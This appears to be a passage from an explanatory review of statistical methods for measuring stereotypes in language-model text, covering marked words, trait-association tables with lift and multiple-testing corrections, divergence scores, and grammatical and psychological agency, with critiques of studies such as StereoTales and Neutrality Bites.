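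A larger prior pulls all differences further towards zero. In the Senate speeches, a prior based on speeches about many topics removed "the", "of" and "not" from the top 20 Republican words and replaced them with "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Because researchers choose priors of different sizes, two studies can get different lists of marked words from the same texts. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which examines caste and religion in generated stories, uses the word counts of all the stories combined as the prior, without scaling them down. In the example above, this would increase the prior from 1,000 words to 20,000 and lower the z-score for "heritage" from 5.2 to 3.4.

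### Which words marked which groups

Cheng and her co-authors applied the method to 2,700 descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in response to six prompts of different wording and length. They collected the descriptions in December 2022 and May 2023. White people and men were the default groups. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the threshold in two comparisons, one with the descriptions of White people and one with those of men.

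| Group | Some of the marked words in GPT-4's descriptions |
|---|---|
| Black people | strength, resilience, community, powerful |
| Asian people | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, heritage |
| Middle Eastern people | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture |
| Latino people | vibrant, passionate, family, dancing |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky |
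| Latina women | vibrant, curvaceous, rhythm |

The double comparison can reveal words that a study of race or gender alone would miss, but a word that passes both tests is not necessarily specific to one combination of race and gender. "Her" passes both for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women, because only a third of the White descriptions are about women and descriptions of men rarely contain the word.

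The choice of default group determines what counts as marked. If White people are the default, the method finds the words that distinguish everyone else from them, and it misses any cliché that a model applies to all groups equally. A researcher in Delhi might reasonably choose a different default and get a different list of words. Cheng and her co-authors defend their choice by citing earlier studies, which found that English web text treats being White and male as the unstated norm and that models trained on such text do the same. The method works with any default. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), for example, applies it to feedback on students' essays, where the default can also be a student without special learning needs.

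Reversing the comparison gives the distinctive words for white people, which in GPT-4's text included "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Monroe and colleagues also give a version of the formula that compares one group with all the groups combined, so it needs no default group.

As a check, Cheng and her co-authors trained a simple classifier, a program that learns to tell descriptions of one group from all the others by their words. This method needs no default either, and the words it relied on most overlapped considerably with the marked words. The classifier was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5, even after the researchers removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender. But a program that always answers "no" is already right 93% of the time when it has to pick out one group from 15 equal ones, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. Monroe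 and his co-authors also object to using classifiers for this purpose because they predict the group from the words, while the researcher already knows the group and wants to know how it affects the words.

### Compliments that carry a stereotype

Almost none of this language is hostile. A standard program that rates the tone of texts from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. None of the main marked words had a negative rating, so a search for insults would have missed them.

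The clearest example of the problem is "resilient" and "resilience", which both models used mainly for Black women and other women of colour. Each description is flattering by itself, but together they suggest that hardship is a normal part of these women's lives and that their role is to endure it. Cheng and her co-authors cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that praising people for coping makes it easier to leave the causes of the hardship unaddressed. The health research concerns women who live with this ideal, so it does not show that reading a chatbot's description does similar harm.

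A few of the words seem to reflect deliberate attempts to avoid stereotypes. GPT-3.5's marked words included "independent" for women but not for men, and "leader" and "powerful" for Black people but for no other racial group. Cheng and her co-authors suspect that these words come from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but they could not check because the company had not described those efforts in enough detail. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, they argue that such words can reinforce the stereotype, because calling only women independent implies that men can be assumed to be independent.

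If many Black women describe themselves as resilient, the models may only be repeating what people say, so their texts need to be compared with human writing. An earlier study had asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, and also to imagine being of the other race and describe that person. Cheng and her co-authors gave the models the same prompt and counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. These words made up a larger share of the generated texts than of the human ones.

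Several details weaken this result. The models used only the inoffensive words on the lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "criminal" or "lazy", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 even used more words from the list of Black stereotypes when it described White people, whom it also often called tall and athletic, than when it described Black people. The comparison covers only two racial groups, and the lists omit much of what the marked words show. It therefore doesn't establish whether Black women would call themselves resilient as often as GPT-4 called them that.

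Counting single words also loses their context. "Black" is a marked word for Asian people in GPT-4's descriptions, presumably because of their hair, and a count cannot distinguish "I am resilient" from "I am tired of being called resilient". In the Senate speeches, "bankruptcy" looks like an accident unless the reader knows that a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. Researchers can reduce this problem by applying the same formula to phrases and by reading the passages where the marked words occur. Cheng and her co-authors did both to some extent. They read the descriptions closely, and in stories from OpenAI's models they found phrases such as "martial arts" for Asian characters and "worked hard" for characters from marked groups. For the default groups, the only significant words apart from explicit labels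 were "town" and "shop".

### Does naming the group produce the words?

The marked words might reflect the prompt more than the model, since anyone asked to "imagine you are an Asian woman" will probably write about being an Asian woman. For four of the six prompts, between 67% and 100% of ChatGPT's answers contained the phrase "language model", typically in a refusal to describe people by race. Its answers to the other two prompts never contained the phrase, and their descriptions showed patterns like those of the other models.

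The prompts named the default groups too. GPT-4 also had to describe "a White man", and in one example it wrote about pale skin, blue eyes and sunscreen, without mentioning heritage or ancestors. Naming a group therefore cannot explain this difference by itself. It could still make the difference larger, which researchers could test by changing how the prompt conveys the identity.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, testing five open models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 groups, again combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. Each model wrote self-descriptions and short social media biographies. The researchers conveyed identity with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), in the style of a form ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). To set up the role, they told the model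 to be the person, asked it to think of such a person, or gave it an interview in which the person had already answered some questions and had it answer the next one.

Surnames and interviews both reduced stereotyping. The researchers chose four sets of words that Cheng and her co-authors had criticised: resilience for Black people, heritage and culture for everyone who is not White, religion for Middle Eastern people, and gender identity for nonbinary people. Surnames and the interview format each lowered the share of self-descriptions containing such words, in all five models and for all four sets, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.001 in every case. They also reduced the number of marked words:

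| Model | Surname instead of label | Interview instead of direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

These figures are average changes in the number of marked words per group and prompt type, after adjusting for the other differences between prompts. For scale, the same calculation predicts about 32 marked words for Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions of Hispanic men when the prompt uses a label and a direct instruction, and about 18 when a surname replaces the label. Rewording a prompt without changing its type made much less difference, at most 1.8 words on average.

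Surnames may reduce stereotyping only because they convey race less clearly than labels do. If a model does not associate a surname with Black Americans, it will not apply stereotypes about them. Lutz and colleagues found cases where a surname did not convey the intended group. They took their surnames for Black people mainly from US census data, and one model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

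The interview result is harder to explain away, because the interviewee in many of these prompts had stated both race and gender. However, the interview format made some models abandon the role more often and answer as an AI assistant. The researchers removed these answers, and with fewer texts, fewer words reach significance. The large decrease in marked words for Gemma 3 27B is therefore doubtful, since the model abandoned the role in every answer for some combinations of prompt and group. But Llama 3.3 70B and the two OLMo models abandoned the role in at most 2.4% of cases, and their marked words also decreased.

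Some marked words also appear because the models switched languages. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of a model's texts about Hispanic people were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. The marked words for Hispanic men therefore include "hombre", "mi" and "que". Surnames almost eliminated these switches in most of the models, so part of the drop in marked words is probably due to less Spanish. Answering an English prompt in Spanish because it is about a Hispanic person also reflects a stereotype, that Hispanic Americans are permanent foreigners, but this differs from the stereotypes in words like "vibrant" or "proud".

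Researchers can also reduce the prompt's influence by removing its words from the answers before counting. Lutz and her co-authors replaced every name, pronoun and label that a model had repeated from the prompt with a neutral placeholder, and studies of stories can mask cultural words in a similar way. This prevents "Hispanic" from becoming a marked word for Hispanic people, but it doesn't remove words that the model added, such as "heritage".

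### How much text, and how many words?

A z-score depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the difference. Suppose a word occurs 60 times in 10,000 words about one group and 50 times in 10,000 words about another. With a prior of 1,000 words, its z-score is 0.9, so it is not marked. If there is ten times as much text and the word occurs at the same rates, its z-score is 3.0 and it is marked. In the study by Lutz and her co-authors, self-descriptions had on average between 4 and 16 more marked words than social media biographies, depending on the model. Self-descriptions are longer, so at least some of that difference must come from length.

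Small samples cause the opposite error. For *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for members of each of 15 groups and collected only 225 answers. The marked words included "hair" and "oil" for Black people and "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, but there were none for Latino people. The researchers suggest that the model may have no specific bias about Latino people, or that its training data contained too little about them. A simpler explanation is that 45 short lists per racial group are too few. The recommendations for Latino people probably did differ, given that a classifier that also used the model's reasons for its recommendations distinguished the marked racial groups from White people with an average accuracy of 98%.

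Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing equal amounts of text and by reporting the log-odds difference next to the z-score. For "heritage" in the earlier example, the z-score keeps growing as they collect more text, while the log-odds difference stays between about 1.5 and 1.8.

The threshold of 1.96 is also lenient when one tests a whole vocabulary. Even if two sets of texts did not really differ, about one word in 40 would pass it by chance, or about 50 words in a vocabulary of 2,000 reasonably common ones. The formula also treats each word as a separate draw, but a text that mentions heritage once is likely to mention it again, so the true uncertainty is larger than σ. Counting texts instead of words avoids this second problem. Cheng and her co-authors did this when they measured the percentage of descriptions that contained "resilient" or "resilience", and Lutz and her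 co-authors did the same with their four sets of words.

No statistical threshold can identify which words matter. Lutz and her co-authors note that not every marked word is tied to a stereotype, and Monroe and his co-authors admit that their z-scores do not provide a cutoff. Monroe's team also offers a stricter prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero and leaves only a few strong ones. They tested it on speeches in which senators congratulated sports teams from their home states, a subject that gave the parties nothing to disagree about. The test found only a handful of weakly partisan words, including "football", which was very slightly Republican. Researchers could run the same kind of check on text from a language model by comparing two batches of descriptions of the same group, where every marked word would be a false alarm.

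## Counting which characters appear and which traits they are given

Marked words show how a model describes a group, but not whether the nurse in a story is a woman or how often the hero is poor. To measure this, researchers treat each story as a record about one person. They fix one trait of the main character in the prompt, leave the rest to the model, and record the traits it generates. They then test which traits appear together more often than expected by chance.

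### From stories to a table

Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories. For 120 of them, the prompt specifies that the main character is a woman, and 24 of these women have an office-support job, such as secretary or receptionist. Across all 2,000 stories, 150 characters have a job of this kind. A contingency table shows how many characters have each combination of traits:

| Main character | Office-support job | Any other job | Total |
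|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Anyone else | 126 | 1,754 | 1,880 |
| All | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |

Lift is how many times more frequent a trait is among characters of one group than among all characters:

lift = (share of the group with the trait) / (share of all characters with the trait)

For the women, this ratio is (24/120) / (150/2,000), or 0.20/0.075, which is about 2.7. If jobs did not depend on gender, we would expect 120 × 150/2,000 = 9 women to have office-support jobs. The actual count is 24, about 2.7 times as many.

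Lifts from different tables are hard to compare because lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the characters. Here the women make up only 6% of the characters, so lift could reach 16.7, but if they made up half, it could not exceed 2. Lift is also unstable for rare traits, just as the ratio of two word counts is unstable for rare words.

Cramér's V measures how strongly two traits are related across a whole table. To calculate it, one first takes the difference between the actual and the expected count in each cell, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The sum is called χ² (chi-squared). Then:

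V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

n is the number of stories, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, not counting the totals. V is 0 if the traits are unrelated and 1 if the relationship is as strong as it can be. In the example, every cell differs from its expected count by 15, χ² is about 28.8, and V is √(28.8/2,000), or 0.12. V is low despite the lift of 2.7 because few characters are women and few have office-support jobs, so knowing a character's group usually tells you little about their job.

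Fisher's exact test gives the probability of getting at least 24 women with such jobs if someone assigned the 150 jobs at random. That probability is below one in 100,000, but a study of many traits involves thousands of such tests. The largest recent study uses 79 traits in 19 categories, such as age and religion. Traits from different categories form 5,774 pairs, counting each direction separately. Testing all of them at a 5% threshold could produce nearly 300 false alarms per model even if the model chose every trait at random.

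The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers keep. They sort the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. They keep the last result that is within its limit and all those before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so researchers keep the first three results. Without the correction, they would have kept four.

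This procedure can fail when tests depend on each other in certain ways. The cells of one table are dependent because a character counted as a secretary cannot also be counted as a farmer. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows for any kind of dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For five tests, this divisor is about 2.28. Only the first of the five results remains significant under this stricter rule.

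### Stories from 23 models

Le Jeune and colleagues applied these methods in *StereoTales*, published in May 2026. They prompted 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, to write stories of about 200 words. Each prompt specified one of the 79 traits and one of 36 situations, such as a family dinner or robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand, and the stories are in ten languages: English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

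The prompt also called for many details about the character's background, such as ethnicity, religious beliefs and immigration status. This gave the researchers more to count, but most short stories leave such details out, so the associations may be less common in the stories people ordinarily request.

The researchers used three small models (GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to label the character's traits in each story from a fixed list. They kept the majority answer, and recorded "unknown" if there was no majority or the story gave no clear evidence. To check this step, they labelled 30 English and French stories themselves. The models' labels matched theirs in 86.5% of cases. In 8.7%, the models' label was "unknown" where the researchers had found a trait, and in 4.8% it contradicted theirs.

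This check was small and did not cover the other eight languages. It found no contradictions about gender, but 13% of the answers about a character's professional field were wrong, and that category is among those with the most harmful associations. Random errors would mostly hide associations, but systematic errors could create them. This could happen if an extractor tended to assume that Jewish characters work in finance, for example, although the researchers had instructed the extractors not to infer one trait from another.

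An association had to pass three tests. Cramér's V for the whole table had to reach a threshold, which is 0.3 if one category has only two traits and lower for larger tables. The pair of traits had to be significant after correction, and its lift had to be at least 2. The invented example would fail the first test. The third test is nearly impossible to pass when the prompt fixes one of two traits that are equally common in the table, such as having or not having a disability, because lift then cannot exceed 2.

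Across all languages together, 784 associations passed, and human raters considered 118 of them harmful. Each model produced about 200 benign associations, such as children being students, and between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful ones. The list that Le Jeune and colleagues published includes these harmful associations:

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model chose | Lift | Models (of 23) |
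|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 2.9 | 23 |
| Low income | Basic education | 2.6 | 23 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 8.8 | 12 |
| High income | Jewish | 3.5 | 10 |
| Job in agriculture | Illiterate | 7.7 | 5 |
| Woman | Office-support job | 2.5 | 3 |

The lift of 2.9 for non-binary characters is smaller than several others in the table, but it is close to 3, the maximum possible when men, women and non-binary people are equally numerous. In one model's stories, the lift between childhood and asexuality is 116.7, mainly because stories so rarely mention asexuality.

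Six of the harmful associations appeared in all 23 models, while about a quarter appeared in only one. The share that appeared in at least half the models is 25% in the paper's main text but 20% in an appendix. The published list supports the lower figure, since 24 of its 118 associations appeared in at least half the models. The researchers suspect that models share associations because companies use similar training data and safety methods, but they did not test this.

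Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models with higher scores on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks them by users' votes, tended to produce slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Google's models produced 35 to 45 harmful associations and OpenAI's 22 to 33, but there were too few models per company for a meaningful statistical comparison. These counts are also a rough way to compare models, because the tests can detect more associations when a model mentions more traits per story.

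### Which associations count as harmful

All 247 raters lived in Britain, and about 90% of them were White. They saw each association as a sentence, without the stories behind it, and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each association received about eight ratings, and Le Jeune and colleagues classed it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 ("agree").

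The raters also judged whether each pattern was common in real life. Most thought people with low incomes often do have only a basic education, but still considered the association harmful. The researchers argue that stories which keep casting poor people as uneducated can reinforce prejudice even if the association is statistically accurate.

The classification of any single association is uncertain because, with eight ratings, one or two people can decide it. Some of the results are strange. The raters considered it harmful to link city life with childlessness (an average of 4.3) but not to link childhood with homelessness (1.6), and one association counted as harmful with an average of only 2.9. The researchers regard their totals as minimums because British raters may miss stereotypes from elsewhere.

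The 23 models also rated the associations. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Some of the disagreement must come from chance, because so few people rated each association, but some was systematic. The models rated stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. These differences were small, at most about 0.3 points, but they occurred in models from different companies.

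Education and income are also among the categories where models produced the most harmful associations. A developer who uses a model to screen its own stories for stereotypes would therefore be relying on it in the categories where it judges them least reliably.

### Changing the language and the instructions

The number of harmful associations varied little between languages, with 150 in English, 157 in Arabic and 171 in Italian, but the associations themselves differed. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, several models linked Latin American immigrants with little education, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages that the models associate with developing countries. Only a few harmful associations, such as the one between office-support jobs and women, appeared in all ten languages.

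This probably exaggerates how much the languages differ. Each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language, so an association could exist in all ten languages but reach significance in only two. The researchers reduced the problem by counting only associations that at least two models had produced. The associations also clustered by region. French, Italian and Dutch shared many of them, although Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two. Spanish and Portuguese were also similar, but less so.

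The differences arise partly because models set their stories in different places depending on the prompt's language. When the prompt was in Hindi, 84% of the characters whose origin was known came from southern Asia. In Portuguese, 80% came from Latin America, and in English, 37% came from Latin America and 33% from North America. The researchers therefore dropped the lift threshold when they compared languages, because a trait's lift depends on how common the trait is overall.

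Before running the tests, the researchers listed the majority and minority groups for each language. They predicted that models would write fewer harmful associations about the majority in its own language and more about minorities. The significant results fit this prediction with two exceptions, one of which was that harmful associations about Christians were more common in the languages of mainly Christian communities. The researchers' explanation is that a Christian character in an English story is often a poor Latin American immigrant, so stereotypes about immigrants get counted as stereotypes about Christians. A table of two traits cannot separate these stereotypes, and the same problem could affect other associations in the study.

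The researchers also tried to reduce the associations by adding an instruction to the prompt. This table counts the associations that appeared in at least two models:

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Write with fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The general request for fairness had no measurable effect. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes significantly reduced the total number of associations, but the drop in harmful ones was not significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (the p-value rose from 0.039 to 0.118). Harmful associations made up about a quarter of the total under all three conditions, so the instruction seems to have reduced associations in general rather than harmful ones in particular.

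Six of the study's seven authors work for Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems and so benefits if people believe models need more testing. They have released the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results or repeat the ratings with people from other countries.

### Groups that hardly appear

Lift only compares the traits of characters who appear, so a group can be almost absent from a model's stories without any unusual lift. Le Jeune and colleagues report that even models from the same company differed when the prompt left gender open. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

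Shieh and colleagues counted which characters appeared in 500,000 texts written by five models from 2023, and what roles they had. In stories about school, Claude 2.0 used the name Juan for a struggling student 1,380 times and for a star student once. Someone who counted only appearances would have concluded that characters named Juan were well represented. The researchers found harm to every non-dominant group they examined in the American context. The stereotypes included the "perpetual foreigner", whom others never accept as a fellow citizen, and the "white savior", a White character who rescues everyone else. All five models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

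Newer models also leave groups out. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives there. They used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit), four places and up to three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 23,800 stories. Animal stories are useful here because the prompt doesn't indicate the character's gender, and developers have probably paid less attention to them than to stories about doctors and nurses.

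The researchers determined each animal's gender from its pronouns. Since "she" in a story about a bear might refer to a farmer the bear meets, they used the program FastCoref to work out which pronouns belonged to the animal. They compared its results with their own labels for 200 stories, and its average F1 score was 0.95. This score combines the share of the program's labels that were correct with the share of the true labels that it found, and 1 is perfect. They then checked by hand the stories in which the program had found no gender.

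The comparison with people comes from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, completed an almost identical story.

| Writer | Female (%) | Male (%) | No gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| All six models | 2.2 | 40.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 62.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 40.2 | 57.0 |
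| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 62.7 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2 | 27.9 | 71.9 |

More than half of the female characters were cats. Only eight of the 3,400 bears were female, and all nine of Mistral Medium 3.1's female characters were cats. The models called characters without a gender "it" (38% of all stories) or gave them no pronoun (19%), and used "they" for a single animal only twice. The choice of place and the temperature made little difference overall. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, wrote far more male characters than GPT-4o did.

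Finkley and colleagues conclude that people were six times as likely as the models to write a female character. But the people only completed stories about a river, while the models also wrote about a farm, a kitchen and a store. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the characters were female and 31.6% were male. In river stories alone, people wrote female characters about five times as often as the models, and male characters more often too. Among characters with a gender, however, 92% of the models' were male, compared with 75% of people's. Whether the models exaggerate the human preference for male animals therefore depends on whether one counts characters without a gender.

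The readers of one magazine who chose to answer a survey may not represent people in general, so published books are a useful second comparison. *Animal characters* (Walsh, 2025) found twice as many male animals as female ones in about 300 popular picture books. The ratio was about three to one in the survey and about 11 to one in the models' river stories.

In a statement from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh suggests that companies have trained their models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and that this has almost erased female animals from the models' writing. The study could not test this idea because most companies do not disclose how they train their models. Another possible explanation is that English speakers often call animals "it". Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would help distinguish the two explanations.

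The researchers would prefer models to assign genders more evenly instead of avoiding gender, which would produce more female characters. The study did not examine how children imagine a bear that the story calls "it". If they assume it is male, as many of the survey's respondents did with a bear of unstated gender, avoiding gender does little for girls looking for characters like themselves.

### Treating groups alike and matching the population

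In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) calculated one score for differences between groups and another for differences from American population figures, because a model can treat all groups alike and still misrepresent every one of them. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+. Each model described a person in 200 words and then chose the person's religion, politics, sexual orientation and social class from a list. The prompt gave either a label, such as "a Hispanic man", or only a first name, such as "Juan".

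The stereotype score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all the possible answers, such as the different religions. For each of gender, race and age, the researchers found the two most different groups, then averaged the three divergences.

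For example, when GPT-4o mini described people by label, it made every White person Christian, 98% of Asian people Buddhist, and the other 2% of Asian people non-religious. The divergence for race is therefore 1. It is also 1 for age, because every Baby Boomer was Christian and every Millennial had no religion. For gender it is about 0.06. The stereotype score is the average of the three, 0.687.

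The deviation score is the share of statistical tests in which a model's figures differ significantly from the corresponding American ones. GPT-4o mini's results for politics show why both scores are useful. When the prompt gave only a name, the model made almost everyone liberal, whatever their gender, race or age, so its stereotype score was close to perfect, at 0.007, but its deviation score was 0.889. A model that reproduced the population exactly would have a deviation score near 0 but a stereotype score above 0, because real groups differ in religion and politics.

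Both scores can mislead. The deviation score counts how many differences are significant, regardless of their size. The researchers had 500 texts for each gender when they used names but only 50 for most other groups, so they could detect much smaller differences for gender. The stereotype score depends on how the prompt conveys the group. The models described 72% to 82% of the people with White names as Jewish, but GPT-4o mini described none of the people labeled "White" as Jewish. The researchers chose the names most specific to White babies in New York, and many of these are probably Jewish names. The models may therefore have made a reasonable guess from the name rather than stereotyped White people.

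The prompt can also cause deviations by requiring details that a writer would normally leave out. Given only a man's name, GPT-4o mini made 93% of the men gay or bisexual, and the other three models also made most people gay or bisexual. The researchers suggest that texts on the web mention sexual orientation more often when someone is not heterosexual, which would be an effect of markedness.

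## Analysing grammar, agency and tone

"Amir rescued Sofia from the river" and "Sofia rescued Amir from the river" contain the same words, so a word count cannot distinguish them. A table of characters and traits would also record one man and one woman for each sentence. Researchers have to analyse the grammar to find out which group does the rescuing. They use related methods to study the wording of actions and the kinds of judgement expressed about people.

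### Four ways to analyse a sentence

Transitivity analysis records who acts, whom the action affects and what kind of action it is. In the first sentence about the river, Amir is the agent and Sofia is the patient. These roles don't depend on word order, so Amir is also the agent in "Sofia was rescued by Amir". Linguists separate verbs of doing, such as "rescue", from verbs of thinking and feeling, such as "worry", because a character can be the subject of many sentences without doing much.

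A program called a semantic role labeller can mark the agent and patient of each verb. *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024), a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century novels, identifies the gender of agents and patients from names and words such as "woman", and excludes phrases that mix the genders. A group's agency rate is the number of times its members are agents, divided by the number of times they are agents or patients.

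A verb's meaning can also imply how much power its subject has. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which examines Wikipedia's accounts of wars, points out that "defeated" implies that its subject has power, while "survived" suggests vulnerability. Researchers call such implications connotation frames and have compiled lists of verbs that carry them. Sap and colleagues used them in 2017 to show that film scripts often give female characters less power and agency than male ones.

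The linguistic category model, from social psychology, measures how abstract a description is. "Dana shouted at the driver" reports one event, but "Dana is aggressive" makes the behaviour seem like a permanent trait. Its four levels are verbs that describe a visible action ("shouted"), verbs that interpret it ("insulted"), verbs for a lasting state ("despises") and adjectives ("aggressive"). Researchers commonly score these from 1 to 4 and average the scores over a text. People tend to use more abstract wording for behaviour they expect from a group, so a difference in abstraction can reveal a stereotype even if both descriptions are accurate.

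Appraisal analysis classifies evaluations by what they evaluate. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) uses its three main types: affect (feelings), judgement (people's character and behaviour) and appreciation (the quality of things, such as texts or performances). "Nadia's report is thorough" is appreciation, and "Nadia is a good girl" is judgement. A program that measures only positive tone might rate the two sentences alike, even though only the first is about Nadia's work.

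The fourth method scores how a text portrays people on warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. "Ruth brings soup to her neighbours" suggests warmth, and "Ruth negotiated the merger" suggests competence, though neither sentence names a trait. Researchers get the scores from word lists, human raters or another language model. Many use the closely related terms communion (concern for others) and agency (ambition and assertiveness). "Agency" therefore has both a grammatical and a psychological meaning in this research, and a text can score high on one and low on the other.

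### Reference letters written by early chatbots

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, measured psychological agency in reference letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model. Earlier research had found that human letter writers more often describe men as leaders and women as kind or helpful, and that readers consider people described as leaders more employable.

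Wan and her co-authors gave the models biographies based on Wikipedia, each in a male and a female version with the same career. They collected 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic (showing agency) or communal. The researchers compared the letters for men and women using a t-value, which, like the z-score for marked words, is a difference divided by its uncertainty. Positive values in this table mean that the letters for men scored higher:

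| Share of sentences that are | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 10.47 | 8.42 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 1.47 |
| Formal | 1.48 | 3.04 |

The researchers counted all six differences as significant, using a lenient threshold of 10%. At the usual 5%, their one-sided test requires a t-value above about 1.65, and only the difference in agency meets this for both models. That difference is also smaller than it may seem from the t-values, because they grow with the size of the sample. If half the letters were about each gender, the average agency scores for the two genders differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both models.

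In one pair of letters based on the same biography, the woman was "great to work with" and the man was "a standout in the industry". Both are compliments, but the first is about how pleasant she is to others and the second is about his ability. The researchers trained the classifier on examples written by ChatGPT, so its way of drawing this distinction may partly reflect ChatGPT's.

They also examined sentences that the models had made up, using a second program to find those that did not follow from the biography. In the letters for women, the invented sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole, which Wan and her co-authors take as a sign that invention amplifies the bias. However, their results suggest that the same was true for men. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic, and the p-value was 1.00, which means the difference went clearly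 in the opposite direction. To show amplification, they would need to compare the invented sentences about women directly with those about men.

### Agency in newer studies

Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, measured grammatical agency in 5,580 stories by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The stories were at most 30 words long and took place in 62 settings, such as kitchens, garages and hospitals. The table shows the agency rates:

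| Characters and setting | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One person, private place | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| One person, public place | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A man and a woman, private place | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| A man and a woman, public place | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The researchers then had GPT-4o classify each character in the 1,860 stories about a man and a woman as a leader, supporter, observer or dependent. In private places, 44% of the men and 35% of the women were leaders. In public places, women were leaders more often than men (36% against 31%), and half of the men were observers.

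In public places, then, men were more often grammatical agents but less often leaders. Both can be true because a grammatical agent need not influence events. In "He watched her and admired her", the man is the agent and the woman the patient of both verbs, although he does nothing that affects her. An agency rate is therefore weak evidence of who controls a story unless researchers also consider the kinds of verbs.

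In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) studied psychological agency in 62,873 bedtime stories by 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3. The prompts described a storyteller, the family's country of origin and the boy or girl who would hear the story, but did not mention the child's interests. The researchers counted words from published lists and compared stories that differed only in the child's gender.

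Stories for sons contained 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. They also had 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for high sociability. In the combined results, stories for sons were higher in agency and lower in communion for all 35 countries and all 12 kinds of storyteller. But the differences are small in any one story. The stories averaged about 186 words, so a rise from 32.1 to 34.9 agency words per 1,000 means about one extra word in every two stories.

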